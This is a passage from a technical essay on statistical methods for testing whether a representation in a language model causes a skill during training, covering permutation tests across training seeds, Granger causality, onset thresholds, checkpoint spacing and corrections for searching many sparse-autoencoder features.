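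The rise and fall in the first run is more interesting than a steady trend would be, because the other measure moved the opposite way each time. But the rise and fall came from a single 204-question logic test, on which the hint's effect was 1.8%, 10.7% and 0.9% at the three later checkpoints. The two measures also overlap, since both test whether irrelevant material in the question misleads the model, and both use the same mathematics problems. Fu and colleagues may be right about the link, but this correlation adds little support for it.

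### When every seed shows the same correlation

One improvement is to calculate a separate correlation for each run and count how many are positive. With ten runs, chance drift would make all the correlations positive only once in 1,024 tries, but a trend shared across the runs would also make them all positive.

Training trends repeat closely across runs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models with six seeds and three architectures, saving 73 checkpoints from each. At every checkpoint they compared from step 80 on, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of about 0.93 or more, even when the architectures differed. Two quantities that both follow this shared trend will rise together in every seed, whether or not one affects the other.

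The order of events can repeat for the same reason. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tracked the effective number of dimensions in a model's activations, which always falls sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovers. With three hard tasks, six model sizes and three seeds, the low point came before the model acquired the task in all 54 cases. But the hard tasks take thousands of steps to acquire. In the seed with published acquisition times, the earliest of the 18 acquisitions was at step 2,600, so the end of the learning-rate warm-up at step 1,000 also came before all of them.

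Acquisition times for the hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. It would be more informative to know whether the seeds with a late low point also acquired the task late.

### Swapping whole runs

A permutation test can make this comparison for entire curves. It works as follows:

1. Measure readability and the task score at the same checkpoints in every run.
2. Correlate the readability curve of each run with the task curve of the same run, and average the results.
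3. Reassign the task curves to different runs, keeping each curve intact, and calculate the average again.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original one, with an average at least as high as the original.

Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, calls this session permutation because neuroscientists swap recording sessions. It keeps each curve smooth, which shuffling time points would not. The test doesn't require stationary series or a linear relationship, and it works with any measure of agreement.

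For example, suppose four runs have 20 checkpoints each, and the scores for the representation and the skill both jump from 0 to 1 in a single step. The representation appears after checkpoint 5 in run 1, 8 in run 2, 11 in run 3 and 14 in run 4. The skill appears one checkpoint later in every run.

| | Skill, run 1 | Skill, run 2 | Skill, run 3 | Skill, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation, run 1 | **0.88** | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
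| Representation, run 2 | 0.80 | **0.90** | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Representation, run 3 | 0.59 | 0.82 | **0.90** | 0.64 |
| Representation, run 4 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.80 | **0.88** |

Every correlation is positive, and curves from different runs have an average correlation of 0.60 even though the runs never influenced each other. Curves from the same run have an average correlation of 0.89. The highest average among the other 23 assignments is 0.81, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

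Now suppose that the skill appears after checkpoint 12 in run 1, 6 in run 2, 15 in run 3 and 9 in run 4. The same-run correlations are still all positive, at 0.47, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.59. But 17 of the 24 assignments do at least as well as the original, which gives a p-value of 0.71.

The test removes the shared trend without anyone having to choose its shape. To see why, rescale each curve to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a correlation is just the average product of two curves. Then write each curve as the average over all runs plus that run's own departure from it:

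$$x_i(t) = \bar{x}(t) + u_i(t), \qquad y_i(t) = \bar{y}(t) + v_i(t)$$

If $\pi(i)$ is the run whose task curve we assign to run $i$, the sum of the correlations is

$$\sum_i r(x_i, y_{\pi(i)}) = n\,\langle \bar{x}\,\bar{y}\rangle + \sum_i \langle u_i\, v_{\pi(i)}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over checkpoints. The first term contains the whole shared trend and is the same for every assignment. Only the second term changes, and it depends on whether the departures in one series match those in the other. Choosing between a linear and a logarithmic trend, which changed the result so much in the eight-checkpoint example, is no longer necessary.

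The runs must be interchangeable, with the same settings and checkpoint schedule. The two runs that Fu and colleagues pooled would not qualify. Researchers must also identify the representation without using the task curve from the same run. This is easy with a probe for a variable chosen in advance, but harder with attention heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads in Pythia-14M that attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In nine other seeds, the heads specialised in different patterns, so layer 3, head 1 in one run need not correspond to the same head position in another. If a researcher picks the head in each run that best follows that run's task score, the selection itself will make the same-run pairs agree more.

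### Bitcoin prices and the mouse brain

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed how misleading correlations can be without such a test. He used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and correlated each neuron's activity, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. When he used random numbers instead of the price, it was significant for 4.9%, about the intended false-positive rate.

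Meijer tried several corrections:

| Method | Neurons with a significant correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 70.5% |
| Stricter threshold for testing many neurons (Bonferroni) | 34.7% |
| Shuffling the time points of the price | 41.5% |
| Using price histories from other dates | 5.6% |

The last method is a form of session permutation. Meijer compared each neuron's correlation with the real price history to its correlations with 1,000 stretches of Bitcoin prices from random times in 2019 and 2020. These stretches have the same slow drifts as the real price history, so they show how large a correlation the drifts alone can produce. Filtering the slow drifts out of the price also removed much of the false correlation.

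The Bonferroni correction failed because it adjusts for the number of tests but assumes that each test is valid. A study that correlates thousands of neurons in one language model with a task score could fail in the same way, and it would have no more independent runs than a study of one neuron. Alternative curves are also harder to obtain for such a study, because each alternative task curve requires another training run, whereas Bitcoin's price history provides plenty.

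### Testing with three or four runs

With $n$ runs there are $n!$ assignments, so the p-value is at least $1/n!$. This minimum is 0.17 for three runs, 0.042 for four and 0.008 for five, so three runs can't reach the usual 5% threshold however well the curves match. With ten runs there are more than 3.6 million assignments, and a random sample of them is enough.

Large models rarely have that many runs. The repeated Pythia runs cover models only up to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

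A modified version, the permute-match test, can give lower p-values with so few runs. For each task curve, it checks whether the best match among all the readability curves comes from the same run. If the two series are unrelated, the probability that this happens for all $n$ task curves is at most $1/n^n$, which is 1/27 (0.037) for three runs and 1/256 (0.004) for four. In the table above, the same-run value is the highest in every column, so the p-value falls from 0.042 to 0.004.

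Researchers can start from the readability curves instead, but they must choose the starting series before seeing the results. If they accept a perfect match in either direction, the p-value doubles to $2/n^n$, which is 0.074 for three runs. If there is no perfect match, they go back to the ordinary permutation test. The lower p-values also require the slightly stronger assumption that the runs are independent draws from the same process.

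Three ten-minute videos of zebrafish were enough for this test to detect that the fish swim faster when they face the same way. Speed in each video matched alignment in that video better than in the other two, which gave a p-value of 0.037. Speed in each video also correlated positively with alignment in the other two, even though the groups had no contact, so a positive correlation alone would have been weak evidence of a link.

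### Allowing for a third series

Harris extended session permutation to test whether two series are related beyond what a third can explain. In a training study, the third series could be the loss. It seems natural to subtract from each task curve what the loss in the same run predicts, then check whether the remainder matches the readability curve from its own run better than the curves from other runs.

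Harris shows that this is invalid. Removing run 1's loss from its task curve also removes any similarity to run 1's readability curve that comes from the loss. Run 2's readability curve follows run 2's loss, which has not been removed. The comparison between runs is therefore unfair, and in Harris's simulation it produced a significant negative result where there was no link.

His solution is to remove the losses of both runs before comparing them. Let $y_i^{(ij)}$ be the task curve of run $i$ after removing everything that a linear combination of the losses of runs $i$ and $j$ can predict. For each run, calculate

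$$G_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \left[ r\big(x_i,\, y_i^{(ij)}\big) - r\big(x_j,\, y_i^{(ij)}\big) \right]$$

A positive $G_i$ means run $i$'s task curve matches its own readability curve better than those of other runs. A t-test checks whether the average of the $G_i$ differs from zero. The test is valid if their distribution is roughly symmetric. Each run contributes one value, so extra checkpoints can't inflate the sample size.

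In one of Harris's simulations, both series combine a step halfway through, which is the same in every run, with a short pulse, which comes at a different time in each run. When the third series is the step, the test finds the remaining link through the pulse. When the third series is the pulse, the test correctly finds no link, because only the shared step is left.

The method removes only linear effects of the loss. Researchers can also include the squared loss, but removing both from each pair of runs uses four degrees of freedom, which is a lot with eight checkpoints. Any control for loss can also remove part of a real effect.

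### How much do runs differ?

If every run had identical curves, all assignments would give the same correlation, and the test result would be nonsignificant even if the representation were the only cause of the skill. A nonsignificant result from a few similar runs is therefore weak evidence against a link.

Averages over many tasks tend to vary little between training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)*, three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The study measured the benefit of training briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text. On the grammar test, the estimated benefit ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

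*Physics of Language Models (2025)* reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the starting weights changed and the order of the training data stayed fixed. One benchmark and a measure of overall prediction error were relatively stable. A researcher who compares runs on overall loss or average accuracy may therefore miss most of the variation that the permutation test could use.

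Runs with the same accuracy can also get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues scored agreement between the answers of the repeated Pythia runs on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that how much runs vary depends on the stage of training. They compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each model size. The models became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They grew apart sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, even though the loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did. Steps 256 to 2,000 should be useful for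 comparing runs, but the public Pythia suite has only four checkpoints in that range.

Individual skills vary most in when they appear. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the first checkpoint at which each of ten Pythia seeds correctly completed a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned this at 160 and 410 million parameters, but at widely different steps. Some of the smaller models never did. Within a run, the skill appeared at about the same time as attention patterns suited to the task.

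The skill and the attention patterns appear together at times that vary from run to run, but this is weaker evidence of a link than it looks. Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads by comparing the checkpoints just before and just after the skill appeared, which accounts for some of the coincidence. A fairer test would define the attention pattern in advance and follow it through every run. They also used only one prompt per task, and they note that different prompts for the same task succeed at different training steps. The spread between seeds for one prompt may therefore exaggerate how much the timing of the general skill varies.

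Some runs never acquire a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities (2025)* found that models trained on addition from different seeds often fell into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers than those in training and one that did poorly. An average over both groups may not resemble any actual run. Runs that fail also have flat task curves, for which the correlation is undefined, but dropping them would discard some of the best evidence. A better test is whether the representation formed in the same runs that acquired the skill. If six of ten runs acquired the skill and the representation formed in exactly those six, the probability of that match would be 1/210 if the two were unrelated.

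### Fast learners and control representations

A significant result from swapping runs means that something specific to each run links the two series, but that could be how fast the run learns. In the four-run example, run 1 was early on both measures and run 4 was late on both. A lucky starting point that made run 1 learn everything sooner would produce the same table, even if the representation had no effect on the skill.

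Other events within a run can have the same effect. In two of the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, the loss spiked and final accuracy was unusual for that size. A spike could damage a representation and a skill together, so researchers should report the result with and without such runs. Shared test questions can also make the two series correlate within each run.

The order of the data, which differs between the repeated Pythia runs, could also cause the agreement, because a stretch of useful examples could improve both series in one run alone. The models trained by Michaelov and colleagues offer a way to check this, because for each seed all three architectures saw the same text at the same steps. If the readability curve from one architecture matches the task curve from another more closely when they share a seed than when they don't, the data order probably causes some of the agreement.

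Researchers can check for differences in overall speed by repeating the test with a control representation that the task doesn't need, such as the topic of a text for a grammar task. Suppose a control representation in the four-run example appears after checkpoints 4, 7, 10 and 13. Its same-run correlations with the skill average 0.79, which is again higher than for any other assignment, so it passes the permutation test with the same p-value of 0.042. The real candidate has a higher average, 0.89, but only because it appears closer in time to the skill. If several irrelevant representations pass the test as easily as the candidate does, learning speed is enough to explain the candidate's result.

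A good control should form at about the same stage of training as the candidate, and its probe should be about as accurate and no closer to its ceiling. Researchers should also choose the control without looking at how well it follows the task score. *Start Making Sense(s)* used two control heads in Pythia-14M whose attention to the relevant word had not increased with performance. That was reasonable because the study compared the effects of disabling different heads, but in a test of correlation, such controls would be certain to do worse than the candidate.

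A control can also serve as the third series in Harris's method, which then tests whether the candidate matches the skill beyond what the control predicts. A noisy control would remove only part of the difference in speed. Randomly assigning runs to different training conditions deals with the problem more directly.

Even with a perfect control, the permutation test wouldn't reveal the direction of the effect. Correlation is symmetric, so the p-value is the same whether the representation improves the skill or practice at the skill sharpens the representation.

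## Testing which change came first

Researchers often look at timing to find out which of two series affects the other. If a representation becomes readable at step 1,000 and the model first performs the task at step 3,000, it is natural to conclude that the representation helped produce the skill, since causes come before their effects.

If a representation appears before a skill, the finished skill did not produce it. But concluding that the representation caused the skill also requires assuming that the measurements show the true order of the changes and that nothing earlier caused both. Neither assumption is safe when the evidence is a set of checkpoints.

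### Granger's definition

Forecasting gives a more exact version of the argument. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that one series causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other, even for a forecaster who already has all other information. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the previous time point, and $\sigma^2(y \mid U)$ the variance of the errors in the best forecast of $y$ from $U$. Then $x$ causes $y$ if

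$$\sigma^2(y \mid U) < \sigma^2(y \mid U \text{ without } x)$$

If the past of $y$ also improves forecasts of $x$, Granger called the relationship feedback.

Nobody can collect all the information in the universe. In practice, as *Granger Causality* explains, researchers choose a set of series and test whether dropping one of them makes a model of the rest fit worse. With only readability $x$ and the task score $y$ in the set, they compare two regressions. Granger's definition assumes stationary series, so for training curves both regressions would normally use changes between checkpoints:

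$$\Delta y_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\Delta y_{t-j} + e_t$$

$$\Delta y_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\Delta y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j\,\Delta x_{t-j} + e_t$$

The shorter regression forecasts the task score from its own past, and the longer one adds the past of readability. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are their sums of squared errors and $n$ is the number of forecasts, the test statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_0 - R_1)/q}{R_1/(n-p-q-1)}$$

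$F$ is large when past readability removes much of the error that the task score's own past leaves behind.

Granger wrote that the test can establish only "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set" of series. If a series outside the set causes two series in it, the test can find spurious causality between those two.

Granger also pointed out that the definition does not work for series without randomness. Suppose $x_t = bt$ and $y_t = c(t+1)$, two straight lines. We can forecast $x$ perfectly from its own past, by adding $b$ to its last value, or from the past of $y$, by multiplying the last value of $y$ by $b/c$. He saw no way to decide whether $y$ is a cause of $x$. Smooth training curves are worryingly close to this case.

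### A lead without a link

The invented readability and task-score series show how easily a lead can arise. Shifting one column of changes against the other gives these correlations:

| Timing of the change in task score | Pairs | Correlation with the change in readability |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints earlier | 5 | −0.92 |
| One checkpoint earlier | 6 | −0.58 |
| Same time | 7 | 0.03 |
| One checkpoint later | 6 | 0.67 |
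| Two checkpoints later | 5 | 0.97 |

These numbers were constructed without any link between readability and the skill. The correlation of 0.97 comes from the shapes of the two curves, because the task score speeds up and slows down about two checkpoints after readability does. Even with five pairs, the standard test gives this correlation a p-value of about 0.006, which makes it look like strong evidence that readability leads and the skill follows two checkpoints later.

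A Granger test leads to the same mistake. With one past change of each series, $R_0$ is 23.0 and $R_1$ is 1.1, so $F$ is 58, far above the 5% threshold of 10.1. In the other direction, which tests whether past task scores help forecast readability, $F$ is 7.4, below the threshold. A researcher who followed the usual rules would report that readability Granger-causes the task score and not the reverse.

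The reason is that the changes themselves follow a trend. The task score gains 8 points twice, once just before a gain of 9 and once just before a gain of 5, so its last change doesn't show whether learning is still speeding up. The change in readability does show this, since it was 7 points the first time and 4 the second. Readability is useful here only because it indicates how far training has progressed. Replacing it with the checkpoint number, which can't cause anything, gives an $F$ of 9.3, just short of the threshold.

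A common cause that acts with two different delays also produces a lead. If overall progress $P$ affects readability after one checkpoint and the task score after three, then

$$x_t = P_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = P_{t-3} = x_{t-2}$$

Readability predicts the task score perfectly two checkpoints ahead, but suppressing readability would not lower the score. The two could plausibly improve after different delays in training, because a probe needs only one usable direction in the activations, whereas a correct answer may need several parts of the network to work together.

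Granger gave a noisy version of this example. In the terms used here, readability is $A_t$ plus noise and the task score is $A_{t-1}$ plus separate noise, where $A$ is the common cause. If $A$ and the two noise terms have the same variance, and $A$ is uncorrelated between checkpoints, knowing readability at the previous checkpoint reduces the variance of the task score's forecast error by a quarter. By Granger's definition, readability then causes the task score as long as $A$ is outside the set of variables used to forecast. Granger's remedy was to add $A$ to the set. For training, that means finding a good measure of overall progress, and loss is an imperfect one.

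Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied whether advertising affects consumer spending or the reverse, and preferred to judge causation by how well a model forecasts data left out of the fitting. A researcher with ten training runs could likewise fit the two regressions on eight and compare their forecasts for the other two, which would expose a model that had merely overfitted a few checkpoints. But if a common cause acts with the same two delays in every run, readability will improve the forecasts for the left-out runs too.

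### Choosing an onset

Many studies of training skip the regressions and compare onsets. An onset needs a threshold, and the threshold can decide the order. In the invented series:

| Rule | Onset of readability | Onset of task score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the first checkpoint | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
| Half of the total rise | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
| 90% for readability, 50% for the task | Checkpoint 7 | Checkpoint 6 |

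A researcher could defend any of these rules, including the one that puts the skill first. Researchers should therefore choose the rule in advance, preferably using the same fraction of the total rise for both series, and report whether the order holds under other rules.

*Learning to Read Out* uses an unusually explicit rule to date changes in the readout, a language model's final weight matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token. It uses probes to predict from a token's row whether the token belongs to a category, such as nouns for animals. A category's onset is the first checkpoint where the probe's accuracy is at least 55% and at least 5 points above its accuracy before training, provided both conditions also hold at the next two checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories had their onsets between steps 128 and 1,000.

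Requiring three checkpoints in a row makes it much less likely that a probe will pass by chance. A probe that only guesses, tested on 100 fresh items at each checkpoint, has an 18% chance of scoring at least 55% at any one checkpoint and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in ten. Its chance of doing so three times in a row within those ten is about 4%.

Probe accuracy should also be compared with its value at step 0. In the same study, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's activations could tell which of two numbers was larger with 86% accuracy before the model had any training, probably because the probe learned a value for each number from the numbers themselves. A fixed threshold of 70% would put the onset of this "representation" at step 0, before every skill.

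*Learning to Read Out* also compared the category probes with three null probes. One used only superficial facts about each token, such as length and frequency. Another was trained to recognise random sets of tokens that matched the category on those facts, and the third was trained on shuffled labels. By step 512, the probes for 33 of the 35 categories beat 95% of the results from both the random sets and the shuffled labels, and by step 1,000 all 35 did.

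Even so, one of the onsets was false because variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers kept all variants of a word in the same set, the category of nouns for relations stayed at exactly 50% throughout training. The median onset for all the categories didn't change.

### The more sensitive measurement comes first

Two measurements of the same skill can show different onsets. *Learning to Read Out* tested Pythia-6.9B on sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", which should continue with "likes" and not "like". At the end of training, the model scored the correct form above the wrong one in 75% of the sentences, but the correct form was never its top choice among all tokens. Researchers would therefore find an onset for this skill if they compared the two forms, but not if they waited for the correct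 form to become the model's top choice.

A probe is usually a more sensitive test than the model's output. It is trained on the correct labels and normally has only a few answers to choose from, while the model has to pick the right token from tens of thousands. In Xun's Pythia models, probes were nearly perfect long before the outputs were. Some of this kind of lead comes from the difference in sensitivity and would appear even if the representation and the skill developed together.

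Measurement noise can also make one measure appear to lead another in a Granger test. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) analysed how noise affects the presence and apparent strength of Granger causality. As a simple case, suppose that readability and the task score measure the same underlying quantity with no delay. The quantity has a variance of 1 and keeps 80% of its distance from the mean from one checkpoint to the next. The probe has a large test set, so its noise variance is only 0.1, while the task score's is 1.

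Adding the previous readability value to a forecast based on the previous task score reduces the variance of the forecast errors by 16%. Adding the previous task score to a forecast of readability reduces the error variance by only 1%. This difference arises because readability is measured with less noise, so it is not evidence that readability drives the skill. Using as many test items for the task as for the probe would make the comparison fairer, as would repeating the test with noise added to the readability series.

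### What the checkpoints can separate

Checkpoints locate each onset only to within an interval. If a probe first passes its threshold at step 1,000 and the previous checkpoint was at step 512, the onset lies between those steps. The order of two onsets is known only when their intervals don't overlap.

*Learning to Read Out* tested whether Pythia-6.9B matched the verb to the subject in phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. By the next checkpoint, at step 1,000, the model's choices had improved. The probe clearly succeeded first, but its lead appears at only one checkpoint, and the paper notes that the checkpoint grid "cannot resolve" its length. The lead could have lasted a few steps or several hundred.

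Sparse checkpoints can also reverse the apparent order of the two changes when a researcher measures them at different intervals. Suppose a representation forms at step 2,100 and the skill at step 2,900. If the researcher runs the task test every 1,000 steps and the probe, which takes more compute, every 4,000, they will date the skill to step 3,000 and the representation to step 4,000. Granger warned that infrequent measurement can make a delayed effect look instantaneous in a Granger test. It can also make a one-way effect look like feedback.

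When checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, the number of steps between one checkpoint and the next changes during training. In the Pythia suite, it is one step at the start and 1,000 steps later on. A Granger regression that treats these as the same lag has no clear interpretation. The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured in steps or as a ratio. A lead from step 10 to step 100 is 90 steps and a factor of 10, while a lead from step 50,000 to step 60,000 is 10,000 steps but only a factor of 1.2.

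Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the timing of two kinds of attention head in three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads, introduced earlier, continue repeated patterns. Attention sinks put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Xu examined roughly ten checkpoints per model, with logarithmic spacing, and recorded the first one at which each model reached various milestones:

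| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 30% of heads are sinks | 80 billion | 264 billion | 104 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

In Pythia 1B, the induction heads and the first sinks both appear at the checkpoint at about 6 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint in the comparison was at about 1 billion, so either could have formed billions of tokens before the other. Xu rightly attributes the tie to the checkpoint spacing and doesn't treat it as evidence of a single transition. The public suite has two more checkpoints in that gap, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the wide spacing was partly due to the choice of checkpoints.

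For the other two models, Xu concludes that induction heads came 10 to 20 times earlier, measured in tokens. That figure counts sinks as having arrived only once half of the heads are sinks. With the 10% milestone, the gap in OLMoE shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of 2. In OLMo it stays at 11.5, because the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had induction heads, and 3.5% of its heads were sinks. Sinks took much longer to spread through that model, but its public checkpoints start too late to establish which kind of head appeared first.

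Xu also describes an early signal of head formation, the effective number of dimensions in a head's output. In one Pythia head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens. The head's selectivity, which compares its attention to the relevant token with its attention elsewhere, did not pass the induction threshold of 50 until 6.3 billion tokens. Selectivity had already risen from 0.2 to 3.9 at the checkpoint between those two points, so with a lower threshold the signal would have appeared only one checkpoint earlier than selectivity.

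The signal was high at or before the threshold in all ten induction heads that Xu sampled. However, these heads all finished training as induction heads, and the signal is also high in attention sinks and in other heads in the first two layers. A signal that rises early in many kinds of head will come before whatever each of them later does. It may be a useful early sign that a head is specialising, but it provides little evidence about what causes induction in particular.

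### Autocorrelation and short series

A Granger test often doesn't correct for the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints, even though it includes the past of the series it forecasts. In *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) simulated unrelated stationary series of 512 values and smoothed them with filters, which makes neighbouring values more alike. The standard tests gave too many false positives, especially after heavier smoothing, and including more past values made the problem worse.

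In recordings of brain activity, one standard version of the Granger test gave false positives more than 65% of the time instead of 5%. Filtering out the autocorrelation beforehand didn't reliably solve the problem. Replacing the number of observations with the effective number, which is smaller when both series change slowly, did solve it in the experiments.

Ordinary Granger tests became accurate in the simulations when the series were long enough, but studies of training rarely have even 512 checkpoints. Smoothing the curves first would make the problem worse. The correction assumes stationary series, so it wouldn't remove the false result in the invented example.

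Tests on short series also miss real effects. The eight invented checkpoints give seven changes. With one past change of each series, the test has six forecasts and three degrees of freedom, so past readability has to remove 77% of the remaining squared error for the result to be significant. With two past changes of each, there are five forecasts and five coefficients, so the longer regression fits perfectly whatever the data, and the test cannot be done. With thirty changes, and one past change of each series in the test, readability would need to remove only 14% of the remaining error.

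### Why a representation can really come first

Some leads are real, and the structure of a network gives a good reason to expect them. A model produces a token's logit by multiplying the last layer's activations $h$ by that token's row $w$ of the readout. If these have become $h'$ and $w'$ by a later checkpoint, the change in the logit has three parts, as *Learning to Read Out* points out:

$$h'w' - hw = (h'-h)\,w + h\,(w'-w) + (h'-h)(w'-w)$$

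Because of the middle term, the output can improve while the activations stay the same. In the toy robot example, the activations are (3, 4) when the robot faces east and (−3, 4) when it faces west. Suppose the readout's row for "east" minus its row for "west" is (0, 1). The margin for "east" is then 4 in both cases, so the model always answers "east" and is right half the time. If training changes that difference to (1, 0), the margins become 3 and −3, and the model is always right. A probe could have read the robot's direction perfectly at both checkpoints.

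To test whether the output layer's learning speed affects the delay, the study trained small models that differed only in that layer's learning rate. It compared how well a probe and the model's own output identified whether the next token was common or rare. The gap between them closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but not until step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Each setting was run only once, and changing how fast the output layer learns also changes the activations during training. Still, the result suggests that the length of the delay can depend on how fast the output layer learns, not only on when the representation forms.

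In Pythia-6.9B, the activations had to change as well as the readout before the model could use the information. Even the best readout from other intermediate checkpoints chose between "is" and "are" at chance when applied to the model's activations from step 512.

The delay can be much longer in grokking, where a network gets nearly every training example right but fails on new ones until it improves abruptly much later. *Two Speeds of Learning* studied this in small networks that learned tasks such as finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 113. It measured the quality of the representation by its critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which a linear classifier can separate the answers at least half the time. A lower critical dimension means a cleaner representation.

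The critical dimension fell gradually, starting before test accuracy jumped. If the representation had formed only at the jump, the critical dimension would have stayed level until then. Depending on the task and type of network, about 20% to 80% of the total fall for training examples, and 5% to 50% for test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. During this period, updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples. This bias was strongest around the time the network had learned all its training examples, and it was much smaller in versions of the tasks without grokking.

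So the representation was improving before the skill appeared, and the account of why the skill took longer is plausible. But the lead is small for some networks, where only about 5% of the improvement on test examples came first. The readout in these networks also helps shape the representation it later uses, because the training signal from each error reaches the earlier layers through the readout's weights.

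A skill can appear late even when no representation was building up beforehand. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examined a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, in which the network starts with unusually large weights and trains on only 1,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the representation was getting worse, with probe accuracy falling and the critical dimension rising. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the delay disappeared. The task curve looked like any other case of grokking, so a researcher who inferred a hidden build-up from it alone would have been wrong.

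### What a late representation rules out

Timing is better for ruling out a candidate than for confirming one, because a representation that reliably appears after the skill can't have first produced it. If both orders were equally likely, the chance of the skill appearing first in all of eight independent runs would be 1 in 256.

This test works only if the probe would detect the representation if it were there. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, while the probe for the relevant variable is right 51% of the time on 300 items. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy goes up to about 57%. A model that relied on that variable alone couldn't reach 90% with so little information about it, so either the model gets the answer some other way or the probe is missing information the model has. The probe might be at the wrong layer or token, or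 the model might store the variable in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Researchers can check for this by probing every layer and several token positions, and by trying a more flexible probe with suitable controls. They can also use the same kind of probe on another variable that the model must already represent at that checkpoint. If the probe decodes that variable easily but cannot decode the candidate at all, the evidence for a late onset is much stronger.

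Even then, a representation that forms late may be important. It could take over a job from another part of the network, or raise performance on a skill from 60% to 90% after something else had brought it to 60%. To test for the later improvement, researchers would have to compare when the representation forms with when performance rises from 60% to 90%, instead of with when the skill first appears.

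## Choosing among many candidate computations

The tests described so far start with one representation. Many researchers instead start with a skill and search thousands of internal features for the one responsible. Two independent random walks have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about 40% of the time, so if 10,000 unrelated features drift this way, about 4,000 would correlate that strongly with a single task curve. Raising the threshold to ±0.83 would still leave about 500. If the features also rise steadily during training, as many do, even more will pass.

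The candidates often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the activations and a strength, and most of the strengths are zero on any token. Dictionaries commonly have tens of thousands of features.

### Correcting for the size of the search

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. The paper gets a similar result from a language model with random weights. When the paper correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether a film review is positive, some of the correlations are nominally significant.

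The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses Holm's version to compare 24,576 features between inputs where GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, succeeds and inputs where it fails. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24,576, or about one in 490,000, to count as significant. The paper uses this method instead of controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the selected features) because a person has to interpret every selected feature.

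Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did control the false discovery rate. He took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M and looked for those related to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. For each feature he generated a "knockoff", an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no link of its own to sentiment. A regression then received both, and each feature's score was

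$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. When several features carry the same information, this kind of regression may assign most of the weight to one and little to the rest. The guarantee also requires independent examples. Separate sentences are nearly independent, but successive checkpoints aren't, so the method can't be applied directly to training curves.

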